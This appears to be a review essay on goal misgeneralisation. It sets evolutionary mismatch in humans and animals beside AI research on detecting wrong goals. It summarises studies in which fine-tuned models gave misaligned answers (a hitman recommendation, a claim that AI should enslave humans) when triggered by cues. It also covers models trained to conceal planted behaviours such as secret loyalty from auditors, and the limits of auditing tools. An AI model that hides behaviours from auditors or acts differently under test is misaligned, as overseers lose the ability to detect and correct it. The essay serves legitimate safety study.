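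- Count DNA molecules. If everyone uploads and no human bodies remain, the score is zero.
- Count genetic sequences stored in any form. The score then depends on how many genome files people keep.
- Count sequences that do the work of genes, by shaping a real or simulated body and so affecting how many copies of themselves get made. Simulated people who reproduce from simulated genomes would count, but uploaded minds that run without genomes would not.

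Counting stored sequences would overstate humanity's success, because the genes in the files would have done nothing to cause the copying. A company could double the count by buying enough hard drives to store one genome for every person alive. A human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs of DNA letters, each recorded in two bits, so a simple copy fills about 775 megabytes and a copy for everyone would fill a little over six exabytes.

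Counting sequences that function as genes is more reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether uploading would be a success, because a program that reproduces the activity of a brain need not include the genes that built the brain. Cannell's optimism also relies on his prediction that future people will run detailed simulations of their ancestors. The commenter he was debating agreed that a good future would probably contain a great deal of simulated play, sex and adventure, but said this would not be a success for evolution unless the future were full of programs striving to make as many copies of themselves as possible. Cannell answered that any simulation of our ancestors would naturally be full of such striving. It would, but how much this added to the score would depend on how many of these simulations people chose to run.

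As with Byrnes's rival rules, we can't determine from past evolution which count is right. Someone has to choose one, and the choice is fair only if they make it before calculating the score and apply it to the past as well as the future. For example, critics who count only DNA molecules have to admit that humans have done extremely well so far, while defenders have to accept that the hard drives would be a great success if they count stored files.

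We can use the uploading example without relying on the count by asking whether people who wanted to upload would care if their genes came with them. If they would upload just as readily either way, any copies that survived would be a side effect, and these people's motives would differ from the pursuit of fitness in all three respects. Their answers would be imperfect evidence, but even if uploading never becomes possible, the example can help to show that people have proxy goals. It can't currently support a confident prediction that human genes will disappear.

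### The fragile world and the robust world

The commenter who described two possible worlds to Cannell also asked how we might tell them apart without a long wait. In the first, which we can call the fragile world, human drives serve fitness only near ancestral conditions. We can call the second the robust world.

He cited more evidence for the fragile world than low birth rates and the shortage of keen sperm donors. Rich people buy yachts when they could be raising more children. Most of the people racing to build advanced AI are not doing it to spread their genes. Nearly everyone whose opinion he knew would like to move beyond biological life, although he admitted that his sample might mostly represent people involved in AI. He counted the few people who deliberately maximise their fitness as weak evidence for the robust world. Cannell thought it mattered most that ancestral conditions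 ended about 10,000 years ago and human numbers have exploded since.

Cannell's fact rules out an extreme version of the fragile world, in which any large departure from life on the savannah would be ruinous. But growing numbers are compatible with a milder version. Suppose a farmer could have raised six children and raised five, while a rich man today could father 1,000 through clinics and fathers ten. The rich man has twice as many children, but only 1% of the number he could have had, compared with the farmer's 83%. In the fragile world, we should expect that share to fall as people become more powerful, even while the number of children rises.

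Cannell finds such maximums odd because they may be almost unlimited. He has a point, since better technology could raise the maximum so fast that nearly any creature would seem to be failing. Comparing people who live at the same time and have the same technology avoids much of this problem. The comparison favours the robust world if those with the most money and freedom use them to have many more children, and the fragile world if they mostly have the two or three they wanted anyway.

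Fertility treatment provides evidence for both. Many infertile couples pay a great deal for a genetically related child instead of adopting, so their desires may track genetic relatedness, although some may simply want to experience pregnancy or have a child who looks like them. But few fertile couples use fertility treatment to have as many children as possible. A survey of ordinary people's attitudes to a future without genes would be more informative than the opinions of people who work on AI.

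### Predicting failure from a mechanism

Neither side can observe people in a world with uploading, so both have to reason from how human motives work. Biologists have often explained animals' failures in this way. How useful their explanations are as a model for forecasting depends on what the biologists knew in advance and whether they predicted the failures.

Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on a parent's yellow bill to get food. In the 1940s, the biologist Niko Tinbergen presented chicks with model heads that differed in particular features. He and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more often at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes than at a model of a parent's bill. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen already knew that chicks responded to separate features of the bill, so he had reason to expect that an exaggerated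 model might work. But he and Perdeck explained the preference for the rod only after seeing it, citing the angle from which a newly hatched chick sees its parent.

*Tinbergen revisited*, a replication of the red-patch experiments, points out that chicks in the original data pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to a flaw in his method. Results from herring gulls also only partly predicted how a related species would behave. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, tested a long, thin bill on that species because herring gulls had preferred it. The ordinary model drew significantly more responses than a rounded or a short one, but not significantly more than the long, thin one. This shows only that the long, thin bill was not clearly worse than the ordinary one, which is a weaker result than the herring gulls' preference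 for it.

The jewel beetles of Western Australia are a clearer case of explanation after the event. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were studying something else there when they noticed a male beetle trying to mate with a discarded beer bottle. They then set out four bottles on open ground. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and the biologists saw a total of six males mount the bottles. The males did not leave unless someone removed them, and one stayed while ants bit its genitals.

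Gwynne and Rentz suggested in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that the colour of the glass and the reflections from small bumps on it attracted male beetles to the bottles. Females are large, brown and dimpled, and Gwynne explained in Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* (2011) that males had evolved to prefer the largest females because they carry more eggs. He also said that he and Rentz had "surmised" the role of the bumps. Crew reports in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* that the beetles ignored bottles of other shades, which supports the colour explanation. But the four-bottle trial did not compare bumpy bottles with smooth ones.

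A popular ending to the story would fill that gap if it were true, but it should not count as a confirmed prediction. KUNC reports that beer companies removed the bumps and the beetles lost all interest in the bottles. However, Gwynne told Live Science that he had never been able to verify that the brewery changed its bottles because of the research, and Rentz said the brewery never answered their letter.

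Biologists knew more in advance about sea turtles. Since the 1940s, they have gathered evidence that hatchlings find the sea by sight, crawling towards the lowest and brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is usually over the water. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that bright lights behind a beach would draw hatchlings inland. It is less clear that anyone did so before it happened, and the tutorial presents the hatchlings' movement inland as an observed problem that the mechanism explains. People can now confidently predict the same for a newly lit beach, but they can also rely on what has happened at other beaches.

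The turtles also show how to separate a wrong goal from lost ability. *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles* (Wooley, Keiner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hatchlings that head away from the sea from those that wander in circles around the nest. A hatchling that crawls steadily towards a street lamp is competently following the wrong cue, while one that circles may be lost. Knowing that hatchlings seek light makes the first failure easy to predict, but not the second.

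The tutorial's best example of reasoning from a mechanism is about insects that live near water and lay their eggs on solar panels. Gábor Horváth and colleagues suspected that the insects recognised water by its polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly in one direction. They measured the light from the panels and gave several species a choice of surfaces. The insects preferred the panels to water. Adding white borders that did not polarise light made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive.

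The researchers used what they had learned about the mechanism to change the insects' behaviour in an environment that was new to them, but they did not predict the original failure, which people had already seen. None of these studies clearly shows anyone predicting a harmful failure from a mechanism before any animal had suffered it. Tinbergen's rod comes closest to an advance prediction, but pecking at a rod in an experiment does a chick little harm. The forecasts that worked best concerned small changes to cues that researchers could test directly, and nobody can yet test how people would respond to real uploading.

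### Stories fitted after the event

Biologists call cases like the turtles' an evolutionary mismatch. *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* defines this as a harmful consequence of a trait that evolved in one environment and now operates in another. Its main text dates from 2012 and came out of a project involving over 40 scientists. The authors call the trait T, the ancestral environment E1 and the new environment E2. A well-supported claim needs several kinds of evidence:

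- which population has T, and how its members inherit it
- that T existed in E1 and was not harmful in the same way there
- how T promoted fitness in E1, if the claim is that it did
- that T is harmful in E2, and by what mechanism

The paper treats confirmation as a matter of degree, so a claim becomes stronger as evidence supports more of these items. When an environment has not occurred, researchers can collect much of this evidence in advance, but they can't observe the harm in E2. They have to estimate that harm from the mechanism or create a small sample of E2, for example by placing a solar panel beside a pond.

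Critics often call claims about human mismatch "just-so stories". The tutorial replies that a just-so story is an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. This is a good answer to someone who rejects all such claims, but it does not excuse leaving a particular claim untested.

One of the tutorial's examples shows how an explanation invented after the event can still be tested fairly. Towards the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands imposed a famine that lasted seven months. People who were in the womb at the time went on to develop more diet-related diseases than those born earlier or later. One explanation is that hunger disrupted their development. The other is that a fetus adjusts its metabolism to the food available, because early scarcity used to be a good sign of lifelong scarcity, and these children grew up with plenty. The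 tutorial notes that the explanations lead to different predictions. For example, if hunger simply does damage, children starved in the womb should also do badly where food remains scarce, but if the problem is a mismatch, they should do relatively well there. Both explanations came after the event, but researchers can look for such cases without knowing what they will find.

Selective choice of examples is a more serious worry. Human behaviour is so varied that a writer can nearly always find a trait he dislikes and call it a relic of the Stone Age. The definition of mismatch also excludes traits that are harmless or useful in a new environment. We therefore cannot use a list of mismatches to estimate how often new environments cause failure, just as we cannot use a list of plane crashes to estimate how often planes crash. According to the tutorial, many species cope badly with the changes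 humans have made, but others do so well that we call them pests. Anyone estimating how human genes would do in a new environment should count species that do well, such as rats, as well as those that do badly, such as turtles.

A trait can also change along with its environment. The tutorial's example is the human eye, which used to develop mostly outdoors. Children now spend much of their time indoors looking at close objects, and many become short-sighted. Someone who knew everything about the eyes of hunter-gatherers, but not how eyes develop, would have wrongly expected modern children to have the same eyes. Similarly, people who grew up with uploading might not have the motives that we have now. Anyone making a forecast about them has to explain how those motives develop, or at least state the assumption that they will stay the same.

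## How a wrong goal can be found before the environment changes

Developers can test an AI system in artificial environments that separate the intended goal from a proxy, whereas nobody can move people into a world with uploading to see what they do there. Developers can also examine the system's internal workings, or watch for unfamiliar situations while people are using it and let someone else take over when one arises.

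When an agent runs past a coin that a researcher has moved, it has failed, though in a setting where the failure does no harm. Even someone who accepts only observed failures can therefore accept the result. Evidence from a system's internals is a bigger challenge to the demand for historical evidence, because the system may never have failed.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

If researchers suspect that a CoinRun agent has learned to go right instead of to get the coin, moving the coin is an obvious test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way to find, during training, environments that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, even if no one has identified the proxy.

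The paper calls each environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the highest possible score on the intended goal. A "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift" is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in training to β among the levels the agent meets later. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The danger is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

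Ordinary training aims for a high average score, and in practice it settles for an average that is close to the best. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training accepts any policy whose average is within ε of the maximum. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training may therefore accept it whenever:

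α ≤ ε

After the shift, such a policy can lose more than βC on average. If α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 afterwards. Like the proof by Friedl and colleagues, this shows that training may produce a wrong goal, but not how often it will. But the two goals need not agree in every training level, as long as they rarely disagree.

The proposed remedy uses regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the score that the agent's policy can expect there. If V(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π on the intended goal in level θ, the regret is:

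G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. During training, a second program called the adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest for the agent to practise on. For example, a mouse may have learned to run to the corner of a maze because the cheese is usually there. Its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go for the cheese.

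In theory, this is guaranteed to work. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, so if training gets within ε of it, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mixture of levels, including mixtures it meets only later.

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for dishes. In the third, the mouse collected keys and used them to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key was worthwhile. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that had come to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting ones it didn't need. The share of distinguishing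 levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and further runs used either no distinguishing levels or only distinguishing levels.

When the researchers drew training levels at random, the agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. In the dish maze 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough, so there seems to be no safe percentage that holds for every task. The agents that learned the wrong goal scored highly on the proxy goal in the test levels, so they had not just lost their skills.

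Adversarial training usually did much better. One adversary stored and replayed levels on which the agent had shown high regret. Another also made small random edits to those levels. In the corner maze, every version worked when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version combined the editing adversary with a program that calculated the best possible score in each level. Its agents learned the intended goal in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

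But that program relied on knowledge of the mazes that developers would not have in most real tasks. Without that knowledge, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score in a level from the highest score the agent has achieved there. If the agent has never done well in the level, this estimate is too low, and so is the estimated regret. In the key maze, where high scores in the distinguishing levels are hard to reach by luck, the editing adversary did worse with estimated scores than training on random levels did.

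### Proxy goals nobody has thought of

An adversary that only replays levels cannot replay a kind of level it has never encountered. In the main experiments, random edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the editing adversary prevented goal misgeneralisation even though the original supply contained no distinguishing levels, so its success depended on which levels the search could reach.

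Someone who tests a finished system by listing the likely proxies and building a test for each can rule out only the proxies on the list. In CoinRun, a tester who thought of "go to the wall" might never think of "move right", and so would not make the wall permeable to tell the two apart. A search that varies many features and looks for low scores on the intended goal can expose a proxy nobody thought of, because the proxy doesn't have to be described first. But if the program that builds the levels can change only the monsters and the pits, an agent that ignores the coin will pass every test, however long the search runs.

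The tester needs a generator that can produce situations where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and a measure of the intended goal that still works when those situations are strange. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes both, and acknowledges that real reward functions may be wrong in just the rare cases that matter. Checking whether a mouse has reached some cheese is easy, but it would be much harder to score an AI assistant's response to every unusual request, or to say what the best possible response was.

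High regret is also not enough to show that a goal is wrong, since an agent that gets lost in a difficult maze has high regret too. Someone still has to look at what the agent does in the environments where its regret is high.

### Cues that bring out bad behaviour

A system can behave well in thousands of varied tests and still behave badly when a particular cue is present. The clearest evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment.

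In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also recommended hiring a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, the figure was about 50%.

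Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on examples where the user asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the intention implied by the examples matters more than the code itself.

The form of a question also affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. Asking for answers in the format of a Python program made misaligned ones more common, including from some models that had seemed fine on the ordinary questions. In another experiment, the training material was lists of numbers, many with sinister associations, such as 666. Answers got worse as the questions more closely resembled that material.

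In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined whether common remedies remove the bad behaviour or only hide it. They mixed the harmful examples with harmless ones, trained the model on harmless conversations afterwards, or reworded the training requests so that the harmful answers seemed acceptable. They then asked the eight questions in their usual form and again with a cue from the training material. For example, they trained one model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, then asked it for help with boredom on a road trip and on a fishing trip.

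| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Mention of a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

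The fishing trip question gave the highest rate of the three fish-related questions the researchers highlight, while the other rows are averages over all eight questions. The remedies helped, and the last one left GPT-4o with hardly any misaligned answers even when the cue was present. But anyone relying on the usual questions would have thought the problem was gone in all four cases.

Some of the cues were hard to predict. In one experiment, the training material contained 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. To make the 90 answers seem less significant, the researchers added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction about unexpected characters, but they often did so when told never to adopt one. The results varied a lot between training runs,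 and a different instruction suppressed the behaviour much more reliably. The researchers therefore treat the results as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who does not know about the harmful training material is unlikely to guess such cues. Even the right cue may not be enough. If 0.41% of the answers are misaligned, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is:

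(1 − 0.0041)^n

A tester needs about 730 answers to bring that below 5%. If only one test question in 100 contains the cue, the number rises to about 73,000.

These studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues call their setting a toy one and leave tests with full reinforcement learning to future work. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation, describing the former as diffuse harmful behaviour that serves no particular goal. The experiments are therefore poor evidence about how often systems acquire proxy goals, but good evidence that a model can pass a set of tests and still have a serious problem. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

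### A policy that people can read

If testers cannot try every situation, they might look inside the system for the rule it is following. Most modern systems are neural networks with too many numerical settings for anyone to simply read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) describes SYMPOL, a method for training agents whose policies people can read. Each policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting both questions and actions.

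One of the agents learned to cross a small grid called DistShift, where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava always covered the same squares. The agent solved the task consistently, so its record showed no problem. But when the researchers read the tree, they saw that the agent had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It had also learned not to step into lava, but not how to get around it. They concluded that the agent had not learned the general task of finding the goal.

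They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with both in random places, the new tree contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent could solve the altered grids.

This example shows how a fault can be found by reading a policy before it fails. It is less clear that the fault was a wrong goal, because an agent that gets stuck may just lack skill. "Follow the wall" could be a proxy goal or a habit that happened to work. A reader can use the tree to predict what the agent will do without knowing which it is.

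The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for. DistShift is designed to test misgeneralisation, and anyone who knows that the goal never moves will wonder whether the agent has learned to find it. Agents with ordinary neural networks also failed on the altered grids, so moving the goal would have revealed the fault without a readable policy. Reading the tree would be more valuable if nobody suspected which feature to move.

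Such a reading is reliable only if the tree is the policy itself. Researchers often train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour into a small tree, but the copy can be poor. On a pendulum-balancing task where scores closer to zero are better, Marton and colleagues' network scored −191, a tree trained directly with SYMPOL scored −323, and a small tree copied from a network scored −1,251. Someone reading the copied tree would have learned little about the network it was copied from.

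Readable policies can also be much less capable. On a spacecraft-landing task, the network scored 241 and the SYMPOL tree scored −57. Marton (2026) acknowledges in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, that tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text. Developers cannot currently replace a large language model with a 50-node tree, so they have to examine the model in other ways.

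### Auditing models with a planted secret

Researchers can test how well an examination works by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking an auditor who hasn't been told about the behaviour to find it. In 2025, auditors had only a handful of such models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) considered this too few to draw general conclusions and built 56 more.

Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including excessive flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. Many models then revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. Combining the 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gives 56 models.

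The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told that the model it was examining had a planted behaviour and was asked to identify that behaviour. It gave ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. With this tool, a helper model wrote varied text openings, and the model under examination continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Two similar tools raised the success rate to more than 50%. One used a technique that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which the model under examination writes the user's next message. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Without the helper's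 varied prompts, these techniques were no better than ordinary conversation.

None of those tools looks inside the model. Tools that do were less useful overall. In the easiest group, where models had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training in concealment, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. A method that was supposed to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the auditor sometimes ignored relevant evidence a tool had produced, failed to separate it from noise or did not work out what it meant.

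Using varied prompts mattered more than access to the model's internals, perhaps because the right prompt easily provokes some behaviours. Flattery appears in many ordinary answers, and the auditor found it reliably just by talking to the model. A secret loyalty may appear only when the conversation turns to a particular country, so it is more like a proxy goal that has no effect until the environment changes.

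An audit that finds nothing should not be very reassuring. Suppose that we give a system a 30% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds 58% of such behaviours and never accuses a harmless system. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls only to:

(0.3 × 0.42) ÷ (0.3 × 0.42 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

This calculation makes the auditor look better than it is. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and the auditor had to make ten guesses about each model, so the success rates don't measure how often it would flag a harmless one.

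It is also unclear how well audits that find planted behaviours would find goals that arise by accident. The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations, so the results depend partly on how a behaviour got into the model. Nobody planted the goal of going right in the CoinRun agents, and an auditor looking for an accidental goal would not know whether one existed.

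### Questions about a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. These carry much of the information the model is using, but people cannot read them directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations in plain English. Their training covered several kinds of task, including answering questions about a model's instructions and predicting nearby text.

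The researchers then tried the oracles on four auditing tasks. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. In another, the oracle had to detect that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned. Their training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so the oracles could not succeed just by recalling similar examples. In the secret-word task, however, the person questioning the oracle already knows that there is a secret word.

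In the harder setting of AuditBench, where the auditor did not know which behaviour to ask about, activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals. They improved on ordinary conversation for eight of the 14 behaviours, but did worse overall than the best tools that don't need access to internals.

More recent work has found weaknesses in the oracles themselves. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with two of the three parts of the standard training: the example conversations and the task of predicting nearby text. It proposes better conversations and activations from more layers of the network. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in a model's activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. An oracle that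 does not mention a wrong goal may therefore be unable to report it.

Research on emergent misalignment provides some of the strongest evidence that a change inside a model can affect its behaviour across many topics. Betley and colleagues describe a study that broke activations down into simpler features and linked one of them to a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active in response to questions unrelated to code. Other studies changed how often a model misbehaved by adding patterns of this kind to its activations or removing them. These results are better evidence than a correlation because they suggest that the patterns help to cause the behaviour.

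If the same pattern turned up in a new version of a model, its developers would have a reason for concern before the model gave any bad answers. But researchers already knew that the models misbehaved when they found these patterns. A feature that makes harmful answers more likely could also exist without any planning, so a persona is not quite an internally represented goal.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

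If neither tests nor internals have revealed a wrong goal, an unfamiliar situation might still serve as a warning. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) is an early study of this idea in CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent in the usual way, then ran it on levels where the coin had been moved. At any step, the agent could hand the decision to a mentor, a second agent trained on similar levels. Each experiment used 1,000 levels.

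The agent first asked for help when it was unsure what to do. The researchers measured its uncertainty in five ways, for example by checking whether the probability of its favoured action was unusually low compared with training. With each method, the agent reached more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It seldom asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the real difference from training.

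In general, a system's uncertainty can come too late to serve as a warning. An agent that has learned to go right has no reason to be uncertain when it reaches a coin. It becomes uncertain only when going right stops working, after it has made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues next tried a program that learns what the training levels look like and measures how unusual a new one is. It was barely better than the uncertainty measures when it used the raw picture, perhaps because the coin takes up only a few pixels, but it did better when it used the agent's internal representation of the picture. However, an agent that asked for help at random moments did about equally well, and much better than one that asked when it was uncertain. Most of the benefit probably came from having a mentor who knew where to go, particularly early in the level, and not from detecting a change.

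To see whether better timing was possible, the researchers trained two controllers to decide when the mentor should take over. They used the levels with moved coins for this training, which developers could not normally do. One controller used the screen image and called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other used only the agent's internal representation. It called the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both did far better than the other methods, but the second seemed unable to locate the coin.

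The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. This fits the earlier finding by Langosco and colleagues that the coin did not affect the critic's estimates of future reward. It is a problem for any warning system that relies on the agent's internal state, because such a system cannot react to something the agent ignores. But it is useful evidence about the agent's goal, since an agent that does not represent coins can hardly be aiming for them.

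*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which appeared the following year, cites asking for help as a possible alternative when developers have no access to distinguishing levels before people start using a system. Searching for high-regret levels cannot help then, because there are none to find. But Trinh and colleagues had a mentor that already knew what to do when the coin moved. In a situation that is new to everyone, there may be no such mentor, and people may disagree about what the intended goal requires.

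Even a perfect alarm would detect only that a situation was unfamiliar. An agent that wanted the coin would also trigger the alarm in a level where the coin had moved, and would then collect the coin. To learn which goal an agent has, someone would have to let it choose its own action, or at least record what it would have done, before the mentor took over.

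## Whether failures in other systems support claims about a new one

The prediction that a new CoinRun agent will run past a moved coin is based on the failures of similar agents. Statisticians call a group of comparable cases a reference class. An insurer uses one when it charges a new driver a high premium before the driver has had any accidents.

Applied to goals, the argument goes like this:

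- Systems that came from a certain kind of process often turned out to have proxy goals.
- The new system came from a process of the same kind.
- The new system therefore probably has a proxy goal too.

Failures in earlier systems support a claim about a new one only if the new system is like them in whatever gave them their goals. Two cars may have the same maker and paint, but a brake failure in one is a reason to worry about the other only if they have similar brakes.

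Let r be the probability that the new system is like the earlier ones in the way that matters. Let p be the share of the earlier ones that had proxy goals, and b the probability we would give the new system if we had never heard of them. Then the probability that the new system has a proxy goal is:

r p + (1 − r) b

Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of misgeneralising if it is relevantly similar to the old systems, and a 10% chance if it is not. If we are 95% confident that it is similar, its overall chance of misgeneralising is 86%. If we are only 10% confident, the overall chance is 18%. Testing thousands more of the old systems would make us surer of the 90% figure, but it would not raise our confidence that the new system is similar to them.

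### Early examples

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had, while chests remained unopened.

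In CoinRun, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, whereas in the keys-and-chests environment, keys were only a means of earning the reward. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the agent pursued keys partly because they gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did. If so, the relevant similarity between this agent and a new one would be that both were trained with a scarce resource that was always useful.

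Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, lost more and more points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could see the points it was losing, so it had the information it needed to stop.

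This example is somewhat stronger evidence because another team had trained the agent to study how agents learn from each other, not to show the failure.

In the Monster Gridworld, an agent gained points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed any monster that ran into them. One agent trained in 25-step games, when monsters were nearly always present, and then played 200-step games. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It did not ignore apples completely, so its goal was somewhere between the right one and "always prefer shields". An agent trained in 100-step games behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step games.

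The same pattern appeared in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave it ten example conversations in which the model asks for the values of two unknown letters and then calculates an answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering.

These systems differ, but in each case something stayed fixed in training and then changed. In training, keys were always scarce, the partner was always right, monsters were nearly always present and there was always something to ask. This is a similarity in what produces goals, but it is too broad to help much with prediction. Every training process leaves countless things fixed, and most of them probably do no harm when they change. Shah and colleagues propose varying fixed features and measuring what fraction lead to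 a wrong goal. Without that figure, p is unknown even if r is high.

Knowing that a feature stayed fixed during training also doesn't show which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training was equally consistent with a preference for lines, so the result must have come from the agent's tendency to learn some features more readily than others.

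### Hadshar's verdict and what has changed since

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. She drew on published research, a new database of examples and interviews with six researchers. All six worked on existential risk from AI, so her doubts did not come from talking to sceptics. She thought common and well-documented distribution shifts gave some reason to expect goal misgeneralisation, but the examples were few, open to interpretation and harmless.

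All the examples Hadshar found came from demonstrations, and none from a system that people were using. Some of the differences between training and testing were also very crude. Her example of a CoinRun agent that looks for cheese in a maze combines two separate experiments by Langosco and colleagues, but her criticism applies to both. Later work has done little to answer it. Brown and Young trained far more agents than anyone in these early studies, but they too call their mazes a toy setting. When Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on general-purpose systems in 2026, they based their rating on one study. AI agents have since caused trouble outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to show that a wrong goal was the cause.

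Hadshar also wrote that researchers could observe only a system's behaviour, so they could not know what goal it had learned, if any. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper by Shah and colleagues, told Hadshar in an interview that in the existing examples "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal", and that the system might just be following a bad rule of thumb.

This objection was too strong even in 2023, because Langosco and colleagues had already looked at how much reward their agent's critic predicted in different places. Brown and Young cite work from later that year in which Ulisse Mini and colleagues found circuits related to motivation in a maze-solving agent. Researchers have since developed more ways to study the internals of language models, but auditors still miss many behaviours that other researchers have deliberately hidden in the models. Later work has partly answered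 the objection for small agents, but much less for large models.

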